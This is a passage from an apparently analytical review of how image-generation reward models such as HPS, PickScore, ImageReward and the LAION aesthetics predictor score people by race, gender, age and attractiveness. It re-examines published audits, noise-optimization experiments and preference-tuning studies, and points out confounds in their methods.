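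Differences between generators create a similar problem. The two images in an HPDv2 pair come from different generators, or one is a real photograph. If the better generator also tends to draw men, images of men will win more often even if raters pay no attention to gender. A cleaner test would use gender-neutral captions and pairs of images from the same generator.

### White people's share of the preferred images

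For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues report shares instead of results from matched pairs. White people had the largest share in both datasets, at 43.34% in HPDv2 and 40.08% in Pick-a-Pic. They interpret this as a strong preference for White people and suggest it may reflect Western-centric aesthetics.

The shares alone can't support that interpretation, because they also depend on which images the raters saw. Suppose 43% of the people in the preferred images are White. If the share in the rejected images is also 43%, raters showed no overall preference. If it is 17%, they strongly favored White people, and if it is 77%, they tended to reject them. Cai and colleagues don't give the share for rejected images, and they caption their figures as the ethnicity distribution of the datasets.

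Other details suggest that the supply of images had a large influence. Indian people account for 20.2% of the HPDv2 figures and Southeast Asian people for only 1.39%. A gap this large probably comes more from the prompts, the generators or classifier errors than from raters' preferences. Western taste is also a poor explanation because the contractors probably read Chinese, although Western beauty standards may have influenced them too.

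A few prompts or pictures could also shift the shares considerably, because the datasets can count them many times. In Pick-a-Pic, the preferred image stays on the screen and a new one replaces the rejected image, so a single popular picture can win several times. Wu and colleagues found that the 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of its examples. In the HPDv2 training data, one person's ranking of four images counts as six choices.

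Both datasets include the rejected images, so researchers could settle whether raters favored White people by applying the method Cai and colleagues used for gender. They would take pairs in which one person is White and the other is not, and count how often raters chose each. Until then, the reward models offer an indirect check. If raters strongly preferred White people, models trained on their choices should favor White people more than CLIP does, but Cai and colleagues found no such increase. The raters' choices still matter because *FestDPO* (2026) lists both datasets among those it uses for text-to-image generation.

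## How reward models score different groups

A reward model can change who a generator depicts if it gives pictures of some groups higher scores. Ideally, a test would compare two pictures that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender, but changing either one also changes hair, face shape and often clothing or lighting. Audits therefore rely on approximations, and their results depend on which approximation they use.

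### Matched images of different people

Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched images. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people of different races and genders in the same occupation, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings. The reward models were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore is the probability that a model that answers questions about images answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

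The prompts took the form "A photo of a … person" or "A photo of a …". The adjectives came mainly from two psychological models of stereotypes and included "trustworthy", "wealthy", "meek" and "dishonest". Other prompts named occupations. For each reward model, collection and prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender) + error

The scores were first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficients are in standard deviations. β₂ measures the gap between women and men, and β₃ measures how much that gap differs between races. If a reward model responded only to image quality, and the matched images were equally good, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

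The second analysis ranks the images within each matched set by score, with 1 as the highest, and averages the ranks for each racial group. Average ranks can reveal a small, consistent preference but not its size. A group that scores slightly higher than the others in every set gets the same average rank as one that scores much higher, even though the effect on tuning depends on the size of the difference.

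### Race and the tone of the prompt

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for prompts describing negative traits, such as "dishonest". A model that only linked White people with good qualities should have ranked them lower for bad ones, so these two models seem to score White faces higher regardless of the trait. PickScore and CLIP showed smaller differences, and CLIP usually ranked Black people lowest.

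VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. Because VQAScore estimates how well an image fits the text, this means it scored images of Black people as better matches for negative traits.

Tuning on HPS or ImageReward would probably push images toward White people whatever the prompt, narrowing the range of people shown. Tuning on VQAScore would probably push images toward White people for flattering prompts and Black people for unflattering ones. That would amplify stereotypes, though images pooled across prompts could still look diverse.

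### Occupations and the existing division of work

Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, an average of 27.4 per reward model named an occupation. How striking this is depends on what share of all the prompts named occupations.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the gaps between reward models' scores for men and women correlated with women's share of U.S. employment in each occupation. The models tended to score men higher for male-dominated occupations and women higher for female-dominated ones. But men also scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while women did not have the same advantage in majority-male ones.

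A preference for men in every occupation would reduce variety without necessarily strengthening the link between gender and occupation, but a preference that follows the labor market does strengthen it. Suppose a base model shows 70% men among construction workers and 70% women among nurses. If the reward model favors the majority gender in each occupation by a score gap equal to β, the theoretical optimum is 86% men among construction workers and 86% women among nurses. Women still make up half of all the people shown, but the mutual information between occupation and gender rises from 0.12 to 0.43 bits.

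The gaps were widest for the plain faces in CausalFace and smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where the pictures include uniforms and workplaces. A plain face has no other clues to whether the person is a nurse, so gender affects the score more. Generated pictures of nurses usually include scrubs or a hospital ward, so the CausalFace results probably overstate the gaps that would occur during tuning.

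The occupational pattern may also predate any human preference data. CLIP, one of the models compared, did not learn from such data. PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP trained further on raters' choices, so they could have inherited its association between women and nursing.

### What preference training adds to CLIP

Cai and colleagues can separate these two sources better because they compared CLIP with three models built from it: HPS v2.0, HPS v2.1 and PickScore. They used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each prompt, such as "An East Asian woman is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen", with prompts covering 42 activities and seven ethnic groups. Three annotators checked 100 of the images, and in 97 of them at least two agreed that the picture showed the intended attributes.

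The reward models then scored each picture against a prompt that used "person" instead of "man" or "woman". The gender score is the average reward for pictures of men minus the average for pictures of women, in standard deviations. It can therefore exceed 1, unlike the gender proportion score for generated images.

| Reward model | Gender score (positive favors men) | Difference from CLIP | Simpson's index for ethnicity |
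|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | | 0.8495 |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 (p < 0.001) | 0.8492 |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 (p = 0.62) | 0.8470 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 (p = 0.41) | 0.8483 |

Only HPS v2.0 clearly differs from CLIP in its average gender score. If the scores follow bell curves, its gap of 0.60 between men and women means that a random picture of a man outscores a random picture of a woman about two times in three. Cai and colleagues say that HPS v2.1 and PickScore favor women, but on average neither differs significantly from CLIP. PickScore's gender gap also varies widely between ethnic groups, favoring women among Latino people (−0.35) and men among Indian people (+0.15).

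HPS v2.0 scores pictures of men higher than pictures of women, and its training data shows weak signs of the same preference. But the gap in the model's scores is large, so some of it may come from other differences between the pictures of men and women in the data.

Reward models readily learn a gender preference when their training data contain one. In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues trained two new models on 2.94 million image pairs showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, along with some ordinary preference pairs. The gender score was +1.53 for the model trained with the man always labeled as preferred in those matched pairs, and −0.74 for the model trained with the woman always preferred.

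For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues turned each group's average score, s_i, into a share:

share of group i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

They then calculated Simpson's index from the shares and concluded that preference training reduced ethnic diversity in all three models. The reductions are tiny, from 0.0003 to 0.0025 on an index with a maximum of 0.857 for seven groups, and none is statistically significant.

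This formula produces similar shares even when the scores differ noticeably, so similar shares do not mean the models are neutral. Under HPS v2.0, the share was 17.4% for Middle Eastern people and 10.1% for White people. That ratio of 1.7 corresponds to a score gap of roughly half a standard deviation, nearly as large as the model's gender gap. If the gap stayed the same, ten idealized Flow-GRPO updates starting from equal shares would raise the ratio to more than 200.

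This gap contradicts the finding by Abdel Magid and colleagues that HPS ranked White people highest. In the FLUX pictures, White people had the lowest share of any group under HPS v2.0 and a below-average share under HPS v2.1. Abdel Magid and colleagues do not say which version they used. The two studies also used different pictures. An ethnic label in a FLUX prompt could change the clothes and the kitchen as well as the person. The prompts for the ethnicity test did not specify gender, and HPS v2.0 strongly favors men, so it would also favor any ethnic group that FLUX happened to draw more often as men.

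### Attractiveness, age and weight

Mannering and colleagues tested attributes beyond race and gender. They edited 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ with a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a face as a set of numbers and redraws it after those numbers are changed. Each edit strengthened or weakened one of the dataset's 40 labeled attributes, which include "young", "chubby", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive". They used four random edit strengths for each attribute and portrait, producing 16,000 images. The reward models scored these images with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the strength of each edit.

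Of the 40 attributes, "Attractive" correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore, HPS v2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another model trained on human preferences. It ranked fourth for ImageReward. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on newly generated portraits.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Correlation with attractiveness in generated portraits |
|---|---|---|
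| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | not tested |

PickScore also rose with "young" (0.56), while HPS v2.1 (−0.58), HPSv3 and MPS fell with "chubby". Tuning on these models could therefore narrow depictions toward younger, thinner people without changing the mix of races and genders, and a study that counts only race and gender would miss this change.

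CLIP showed no comparable preference for attractiveness. Its scores fell with heavy makeup (−0.33) and rose with "male" (0.28). PickScore and HPS v2.1 started from CLIP, so its lack of this preference is good evidence that they acquired theirs from human choices. Mannering and colleagues used the LAION aesthetics predictor as a second control because, they said, it had not learned from human preferences. But it is a poor control, since it was trained on people's ratings of how much they liked images. They saw no clear pattern in the attributes most strongly correlated with its scores, but the scores rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with a mustache, which suggests a preference for conventionally feminine faces.

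The caption affects how strong the preference is. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, a template that named the edited attribute, and a description written by a language model. The language model's descriptions usually weakened the correlation with attractiveness, but they removed it only for ImageReward and not for the other four models. More detailed prompts might therefore reduce the problem without eliminating it.

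The edits also raise doubts because, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge, making a face more "attractive" may change related attributes or the quality of the image. They therefore tested unedited photographs with HPSv3, which they chose because its training included both real and generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at r = 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of faces with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores in each dataset.

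They also fitted a LASSO regression to the CelebA-HQ scores, which drops weaker predictors as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25. Attractiveness was by far the best predictor among the 40 labels, although, as in the ranking study, better photography could explain part of the link.

The generated portraits are closest to what a reward model would score during tuning. Mannering and colleagues made 10,000 portraits with each of five generators, estimated their attractiveness with a classifier and scored each portrait together with its prompt. Attractiveness and score were positively correlated in every case, but much more weakly than in the editing test. Errors in the classifier, which matched the CelebA labels 81% of the time, probably account for part of the difference. Ordinary portraits also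 vary in many other ways that affect the score.

Even so, attractiveness can outweigh image quality. Mannering and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) for an attractive face, then gave a blurred copy to GPT-Image-2 (2026) and asked it to restore the picture as an unattractive face. The Stable Diffusion picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, but PickScore, HPS v2.1, MPS and ImageReward all scored it higher. PickScore gave it 20.52 against 20.03, which corresponds to a 62% chance that a user would choose it. This single pair was selected as an illustration, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

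### The LAION aesthetics predictor

Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION aesthetics predictor by examining which existing pictures receive high scores, rather than by comparing matched images. They focused on scores above 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. About 1.2 billion captioned images from LAION-5B score at least 4.5, and about 625,000 reach 6.5.

Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" were the most overrepresented in the captions of high-scoring images, compared with chance. They were also the most frequent, appearing in 15,706 captions. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. Only 102 captions contained "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender" and none "nonbinary". Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass the cut-off, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely to.

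These figures measure the filter's effect but don't identify its cause. Pictures with "woman" in the caption may more often be professional portraits, and the predictor may be responding to the photography. Captions also mention race unevenly. Terms for Asian and African people did better than terms for White people, but, as Taylor and colleagues point out, captions often omit that a person is White.

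Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images of works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The researchers interpret this as an imperial gaze that judges art by Western taste.

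The type of object may explain much of this difference. Only one of the 37,709 images in the European sculpture and decorative arts department scored above the cut-off. The department's median score was 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of all. The predictor seems to score flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of three-dimensional objects. Used as a filter, it still excludes most non-Western art in the collection.

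Results from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly modern Western painting, also suggest that the predictor favors realism. Nearly all of Édouard Cortès's street scenes passed the cut-off (208 of 214), compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues connect the predictor's preference for women to the male gaze in Western art, but nude paintings had a lower median score (5.45) than portraits (5.90). Their more cautious conclusion, that the predictor mainly measures photorealism, fits the evidence better.

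They then reconstructed the predictor's history from blog posts, code repositories and an unlisted YouTube video found through LAION's Discord server. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded LAION, built the predictor alone. In the video, he says he picked the network design "just from visual inspection" and weighted the datasets according to his own taste.

About 60% of the training images are competition photographs from AVA and 34% are generated images from Simulacra. The remaining 6% come from LAION-Logos, a barely documented set that 18 volunteers rated. AVA has about 210 ratings per image, but the typical image in the other two sets has only one. In Simulacra, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings.

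AVA's photographers judged how good a picture was for a competition's theme, while the volunteers rated how much they liked a picture in general. Pictures in competitions with themes such as fear tended to receive lower scores. The predictor does not account for the theme, so it could learn to give frightened or unhappy faces lower scores because of their expressions.

### Why the audits disagree

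The favored gender changes with the reward model, its version and the test.

| Reward model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Activities drawn by FLUX (Cai and colleagues) | Slightly favors women |
| CLIP | Edited portraits (Mannering and colleagues) | Favors men |
| HPS v2.0 | Activities drawn by FLUX | Strongly favors men |
| HPS v2.1 | Activities drawn by FLUX | Slightly favors women |
| HPS, version not given | Matched images (Abdel Magid and colleagues) | White men above White women |
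| PickScore | Activities drawn by FLUX | Slightly favors women |
| PickScore | Edited portraits | Favors lipstick and arched eyebrows |
| LAION predictor | Captions of web images (Taylor and colleagues) | Favors women |

The difference between the two HPS versions must come from the models, because Cai and colleagues tested both on the same pictures and prompts. An audit of "HPS" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the version. The two CLIP results probably differ because the tests differ. Heavy makeup could make a face a less typical match for "a photo of a face", and so lower its CLIP score, without affecting the score of a kitchen scene.

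Imperfect matching adds more uncertainty because, as Abdel Magid and colleagues note, their matched images can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tried to avoid this problem by changing only skin lightness within a single picture, in steps up to 15 points lighter or darker on a standard 100-point scale. The test used 54 synthetic portraits from Stable Diffusion XL and 210 real photographs.

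On the synthetic faces, the LAION predictor clearly favored darker skin. On the real ones, its scores were highest near the original skin tone and fell as the skin was made lighter or darker, with only a slight tilt toward lighter skin. HPS v2 favored darker skin on synthetic faces and lighter skin on real ones. PickScore slightly favored darker skin in both sets when used to pick the best of four pictures, and ImageReward showed no significant preference in either. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the LAION and PickScore scores about as much as changing the skin did. Xu concludes that these models mainly penalize departures from the original picture.

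This is a strong reason not to rely on one set of synthetic images, but it does not show that the reward models are free of racial bias. Race involves much more than skin tone, and Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. A model could also penalize every edit to a face and still score unedited pictures of one group higher than those of another.

Xu treats the real photographs as the more trustworthy test. That is reasonable for filtering web images, but preference tuning uses scores of generated pictures, so a bias that appears only in synthetic images can still affect tuning. The most relevant pictures are those the generator produces during tuning, and a gap measured on FLUX or Stable Diffusion XL may not appear in another generator's pictures.

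Scores are also less dependable for prompts outside a reward model's training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that this may apply to prompts such as "A photo of a dishonest person" for some reward models. The occupation prompts are closer to ordinary use, so the correlation with employment figures is more relevant to tuning than the rankings for negative adjectives.

A gap between groups' scores on finished pictures, even if measured accurately, doesn't determine how optimization will change the people depicted. If better lighting raises the score more easily than a different face does, the person may stay the same. A direct test is to change a picture step by step to raise its score, then check who appears in the final version.

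## What happens when a single image is optimized for reward

Researchers can raise a picture's reward score without training the generator. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) describes Reward-based Noise Optimization, which keeps the generator's weights fixed and changes the starting noise until the picture scores higher. Two later studies used this method to test whether the person in the picture changes during optimization.

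### How ReNO works

ReNO uses generators that produce a picture in a single step. Developers make these by training them to imitate slower diffusion models. With only one step to work back through, a computer can quickly calculate how a slight change in the noise would alter the score. ReNO generates a picture from random noise, scores it, shifts the noise in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and one update is

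new ε = ε + η·∇[K(ε) + λ·R(picture)]

where ε is the noise, R is the reward score, λ is its weight and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of steepest increase. The term K discourages unusual noise:

K(ε) = (d − 1)·log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where d is the number of values in the noise and ‖ε‖ is its length. K is highest at a length of √(d − 1), which is typical of random noise. It depends only on length and not on direction, so it does not favor one kind of person over another.

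In one demonstration, Eyring and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for a single color. The car in the picture changed color first, then the background. For ordinary use, they combine four reward models, run 50 updates and keep the highest-scoring picture. They stop short of the optimum because further updates could exploit errors in the reward models.

The weights and the prompt stay fixed during optimization. If pictures of Asian doctors repeatedly turn into pictures of White doctors, and a control objective does not have the same effect, the reward must be causing the change.

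After ReNO finishes, a new random seed still gives the base model's usual mix of people, so ReNO's results do not show what a tuned generator would produce by default. ReNO can have a much larger effect than tuning because it adjusts the noise separately for each picture, while tuning has to change one set of weights for all prompts and seeds, often with a penalty for moving away from the base model. On a test of whether objects have the requested colors, Eyring and colleagues report that ReNO raised SDXL-Turbo's score from 0.61 to 0.78. Diffusion-DPO raised the score of the related model SDXL only from 0.64 to 0.68.

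ReNO also avoids the diversity collapse seen in tuned generators, because each starting noise leads to its own high-scoring picture. With ReNO, the average similarity between SD-Turbo's pictures fell from 0.77 to 0.71 over 50 seeds per prompt. The prompts were general, so the people in the pictures may still have become more alike.

### Changes in perceived race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied ReNO to 15 occupations, using prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". To find starting noise for each of eight race and gender groups, they generated three reference pictures per group and occupation with FLUX. They then used CLIP to search for noise that produced a picture close to these references and to descriptions such as "Black female doctor". The search ran for 200 updates with the gender in the prompt and another 200 with the neutral prompt.

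The search often failed. An even split would have put 450 of the 1,800 starting pictures in each racial group, but the classifier labeled 1,114 as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and 78 as Latino.

From these starting points, the researchers optimized for one reward model at a time, running 100 updates with the generators SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. This isolates each reward model's effect but omits two of ReNO's safeguards, its combined reward and its shorter run.

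Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran a control objective that measures only fine detail in small blocks of pixels and contains no learned information about people. The paper describes this objective as increasing fine detail, but the formula in the supplement reduces it. The discrepancy matters little because they ran every objective in both directions.

The table shows how often the labels changed when the score went up. The share labeled White is calculated from the starting counts and the published rates of change.

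| Objective | Non-White to White | White to non-White | White share afterward (62% before) | Women to men | Men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 0.9% | 95% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 3.3% | 90% | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.4% | 67% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 21.6% | 54% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| LAION predictor | 19.9% | 36.4% | 44% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
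| Control | 19.6% | 9.7% | 61% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The first column averages the rates for Asian, Black and Latino pictures, so the 78 Latino pictures count as much as the 461 Black ones. Pooling all non-White pictures gives similar rates of 88% for HPS, 79% for ImageReward and 35% for CLIP.

Optimizing for HPS or ImageReward clearly shifted depictions toward White people. Under HPS, demographic entropy across the four racial groups fell from 1.42 bits to 0.36. CLIP caused a weaker shift in the same direction. PickScore turned non-White people White about as often as the control did, and it turned a larger share of White people Black (16.1%) than the reverse (8.0%). With the LAION predictor, entropy rose to 1.70 bits, which fits Xu's finding that this predictor favored darker skin on synthetic faces.

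Optimizing for a reward therefore doesn't always narrow the range of people shown, even when the reward model learned from human preferences. The direction of each shift is more certain than the exact rates, which also depend on how strongly each objective influenced the image. The weights ranged from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS and were applied to scores with different scales.

Reversing the objective supports the result for HPS. When ReNO raised the HPS score, 89.2% of pictures of non-White people changed to show White people, and 0.9% of pictures of White people changed to show another group. When it lowered the score, these figures were 25.4% and 30.7%. If raising the score only made the starting pictures unstable, lowering it should have had a similar effect.

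The gender results are also uncertain because the prompt templates for eight of the 15 occupations have a slot for "his" or "her", as in "chef cooking in {} kitchen". If the neutral prompts kept these pronouns, they specified a gender, which probably prevented some of the changes. The rates also combine all occupations, so opposite shifts among firefighters and nurses could cancel out.

### Sexualization under PickScore

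PickScore had little overall effect on the mix of races and genders, but it changed how women appeared. To test appearance, Abdel Magid and colleagues specified gender, and often race, in every prompt. Each prompt asked for a full-body photo of a person, usually in an everyday situation such as holding a book or riding a bike. An image classifier rated each picture's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers flagged anything above neutral.

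Under PickScore, the share of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper reports these increases as 19% and 7%, but they are percentage points because they were calculated by subtracting the flags before optimization from those after it. The relative increase depends on the starting rate, since a 19-point rise could be from 1% to 20% or from 30% to 49%. The largest increase for any pairing of generator and reward model was 25 points, for PixArt-α DMD with PickScore.

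The classifier might flag a woman more readily than a man in similar clothes. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also measured exposed body skin as a share of the visible person, including clothing, hair and face. This share increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so classifier bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the example pictures, clothes disappear and poses become sexualized, although the prompts asked for neither.

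The training data may be one cause. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. But sexual content in a dataset does not prove that raters preferred it. Researchers could test this directly by checking how often raters chose the more sexual picture in existing pairs.

The result is a clear example of stereotype amplification without narrowing. The prompts fixed each person's gender, so counting men and women would not have revealed the change.

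### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues tested whether optimization could override an explicit request. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 ReNO updates with HPS v2.1 on 5,000 pictures per generator. A classifier trained on attractiveness labels for real photographs rated the results from 0 to 1.

In PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In SDXL-Turbo, which had not followed the prompt well before optimization, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPS v2.1 is supposed to reward fit to the prompt, but its average score for PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces became the opposite of what the prompt described.

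Repaired defects could explain part of the increase. One-step generators often produce distorted faces, and Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO fixes such errors. A classifier trained on real photographs might rate a distorted face as unattractive and the repaired version as attractive, even if the facial features hardly changed. Human ratings of the pictures before and after optimization could separate the effect of repairs from that of changed features. Still, a repaired picture that followed the prompt would show an unattractive face, which should rate far below 0.87.

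In a separate run, Mannering and colleagues optimized 300 PixArt-α pictures for 50 updates. A third of the prompts asked for an unattractive face, a third for an attractive face, and a third for just a face. Predicted attractiveness rose in all three groups. The classifier's label changed from male to female for 61 people and from female to male for only 3. Nearly everyone whose age group changed moved to a younger one, most often 16 to 24.

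All 300 faces were labeled White before and after optimization, so optimizing for the HPS v2.1 reward model did not add any racial variety. This run can't show whether optimizing for it turns non-White people White, because there were none at the start.

### Why the gender shifts differ

The two studies seem to disagree about gender. The largest shifts Abdel Magid and colleagues found were from women to men, while Mannering and colleagues found the reverse. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different reward models. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the strong shifts toward men under ImageReward and CLIP, while Mannering and colleagues used HPS v2.1. Under HPS, Abdel Magid and colleagues found changes in both directions, and the share of women fell only from 48.5% to about 47%.

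Their reversed runs bring the studies' results even closer together. Lowering the HPS score turned 24.1% of women into men and 5.8% of men into women. Raising it turned fewer women into men (16.2%) and more men into women (12.6%). Compared with lowering the HPS score, raising it favors women, as it did in Mannering and colleagues' study. PickScore shows the same pattern, while ImageReward and CLIP favor men.

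The face-editing test by Mannering and colleagues gave similar results for CLIP and ImageReward. CLIP scores rose when edits made a face more male, and ImageReward scores rose with bushy eyebrows and fell with necklaces.

The size of the shift under HPS still differs considerably between the studies, perhaps because of their prompts. A portrait prompt leaves little to improve except the face, so a preference for young, attractive faces can have a large effect. In a picture of a firefighter, the uniform and the truck also affect the score, and the reward model may associate the job with men. The studies may also have used different versions of HPS, since Abdel Magid and colleagues cite the paper that introduced HPS v2 but do not say whether they used v2.0 or v2.1.

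The two studies also used different classifiers. Mannering and colleagues used one trained on FairFace, a collection of labeled photographs, while Abdel Magid and colleagues compared CLIP features with averages from the Chicago Face Database. If optimization adds makeup or smoother skin to a man's face, one classifier might start labeling him a woman before the other does. Running both classifiers on both sets of pictures would show how much the choice of classifier affects the results.

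### Could the classifier or the starting noise explain the racial shifts?

The classifier that Abdel Magid and colleagues used relies on CLIP, so it might share errors with reward models built from CLIP. If these shared errors explained the results, those models should show the strongest shifts.

Eyring and colleagues note that HPS v2 and PickScore both use the same large version of CLIP. Yet optimizing for HPS turned 89.2% of non-White people White, compared with 21.0% for PickScore. ImageReward uses BLIP instead, and its rate was 76.1%. Shared errors could still inflate some of these figures, but they do not explain the overall pattern well.

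A harder problem is that the starting noise may be fragile, since finding it took up to 400 updates and many attempts failed. A small change to the noise might make the generator show a White person, as it normally would. The search also relied on CLIP, so some starting pictures may have only just matched the intended group.

The control, which had no information about race, gives a rough measure of this drift. It changed 19.6% of the pictures of non-White people to White, so about a fifth would probably have changed under any objective. The rate was 33.3% for pictures of Latino people, perhaps because the classifier has trouble separating Latino from White faces. Subtracting the control's overall rate leaves about 70 percentage points for HPS, 57 for ImageReward and 17 for CLIP.

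The control may underestimate the drift, because changing fine detail could disturb a picture less than changing its content. PickScore is a better comparison because it altered bodies, clothes and poses in the sexualization test. Its rate of change from non-White to White was still almost the same as the control's, so drift is unlikely to explain the large effects of HPS and ImageReward, though it could explain much of CLIP's.

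Mannering and colleagues found large shifts in gender and age without searching for special starting noise, but all their starting pictures showed White people, so the question about race remains open. One could test it directly by generating many pictures from neutral prompts with ordinary random noise, keeping those that show non-White people and optimizing only those. Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected this way of finding starting noise as inefficient, but one-step generators are fast enough to make it feasible for at least a few occupations.

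## Generators compared before and after preference tuning

Preference tuning changes the generator's weights, unlike noise optimization, so it can change the people every user sees by default. Few studies have both compared a generator before and after tuning and classified the people in its output. The largest of them used video generators.

### Younger and more feminine faces

Mannering and colleagues tuned two image models for three epochs each. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp to score higher on HPS v2.1, and an older diffusion model with DRaFT to score higher on PickScore. The older model takes no prompt and generates only portraits, because it learned from the celebrity photographs in CelebA-HQ. After every epoch, they generated 5,000 pictures and estimated how attractive the faces were.

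Predicted attractiveness rose in both models as training went on, and the scores varied less between faces. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the variation shrank partly because the classifier's scores bunch together near their maximum of 1.

The prompts for Stable Diffusion described faces in some detail. For example, "This female is a young adult and has no eyeglasses" fixes gender and age. If the tuned model still followed such prompts, it could not have raised average attractiveness just by drawing more young women, so the faces themselves probably became more attractive.

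Nothing fixes the person's identity in the face model, so tuning can change it. Mannering and colleagues generated 1,000 faces from the same random seeds before and after tuning and classified each by age, gender and race. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. Pairing by seed is a good design because it shows how tuning changed each face, whereas two separate random samples could also differ by chance.

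The people in the images changed even though DRaFT passed the reward signal back through only the last denoising step. This change is consistent with the loss of variety that Jena and colleagues saw under the same restriction.

Some of the classifier's labels may have changed because tuning also removed visual defects. Mannering and colleagues did not include a second tuning run with a reward unrelated to people, which would show how many labels change under any training. The racial shift also fits poorly with other tests of PickScore. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized individual images for PickScore, the non-White people in them became White about as often as under the control objective.

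### Lost entropy in Stable Diffusion

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* comes closest to answering whether ordinary tuning narrows who appears. It reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL both lost race and gender entropy during preference tuning with CLIP-based reward models. The tuning methods were DPO and GRPO, so the loss is not specific to one algorithm. The abstract does not give the size of the losses, and a loss of 0.02 bits would matter much less than a loss of 0.5 bits.

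In the same study, removing demographic information from the reward model's image features restored most of the lost entropy. Most of the narrowing therefore probably came from the reward model responding to race and gender, or to features correlated with them. If the main cause had been a general collapse toward a few high-scoring pictures, this change should have helped much less.

Tuning can't remove more entropy than a generator already had. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, found only 6 women in 100 SDXL pictures for the prompt "doctor" and none in 100 for "engineer". Gender entropy was therefore about 0.33 bits out of a possible 1 for the doctors and zero for the engineers. An audit that used such prompts could find almost no narrowing even if the tuning strongly favored men, while prompts with a more even split would reveal that bias.

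Tuning can also narrow the mix of people without a reward learned from human preferences. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to score how well each picture matched each of several racial and gender categories. Their comparisons included ordinary GRPO, which scores each picture separately and so doesn't reward a picture for showing a group missing from the others. FLUX.1-dev produced a less even racial mix after ordinary GRPO than before it. A separate experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rewarded seven color schemes, with each color score multiplied by PickScore. There, ordinary GRPO slightly reduced coverage of the colors, from 0.236 to 0.227.

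These runs show that group-based tuning can fail to preserve variety even when the reward includes every category. They do not measure the added effect of human preferences. Tan and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore but did not measure how varied the depicted people were.

### Two pairs of video generators

Cai and colleagues ran the largest matched comparison, using video generators. Their results are still relevant to image generators because the reward models score individual frames and are the same ones that developers use for images. But video generators have their own training data and defects, so the size of an effect may differ in image generators.

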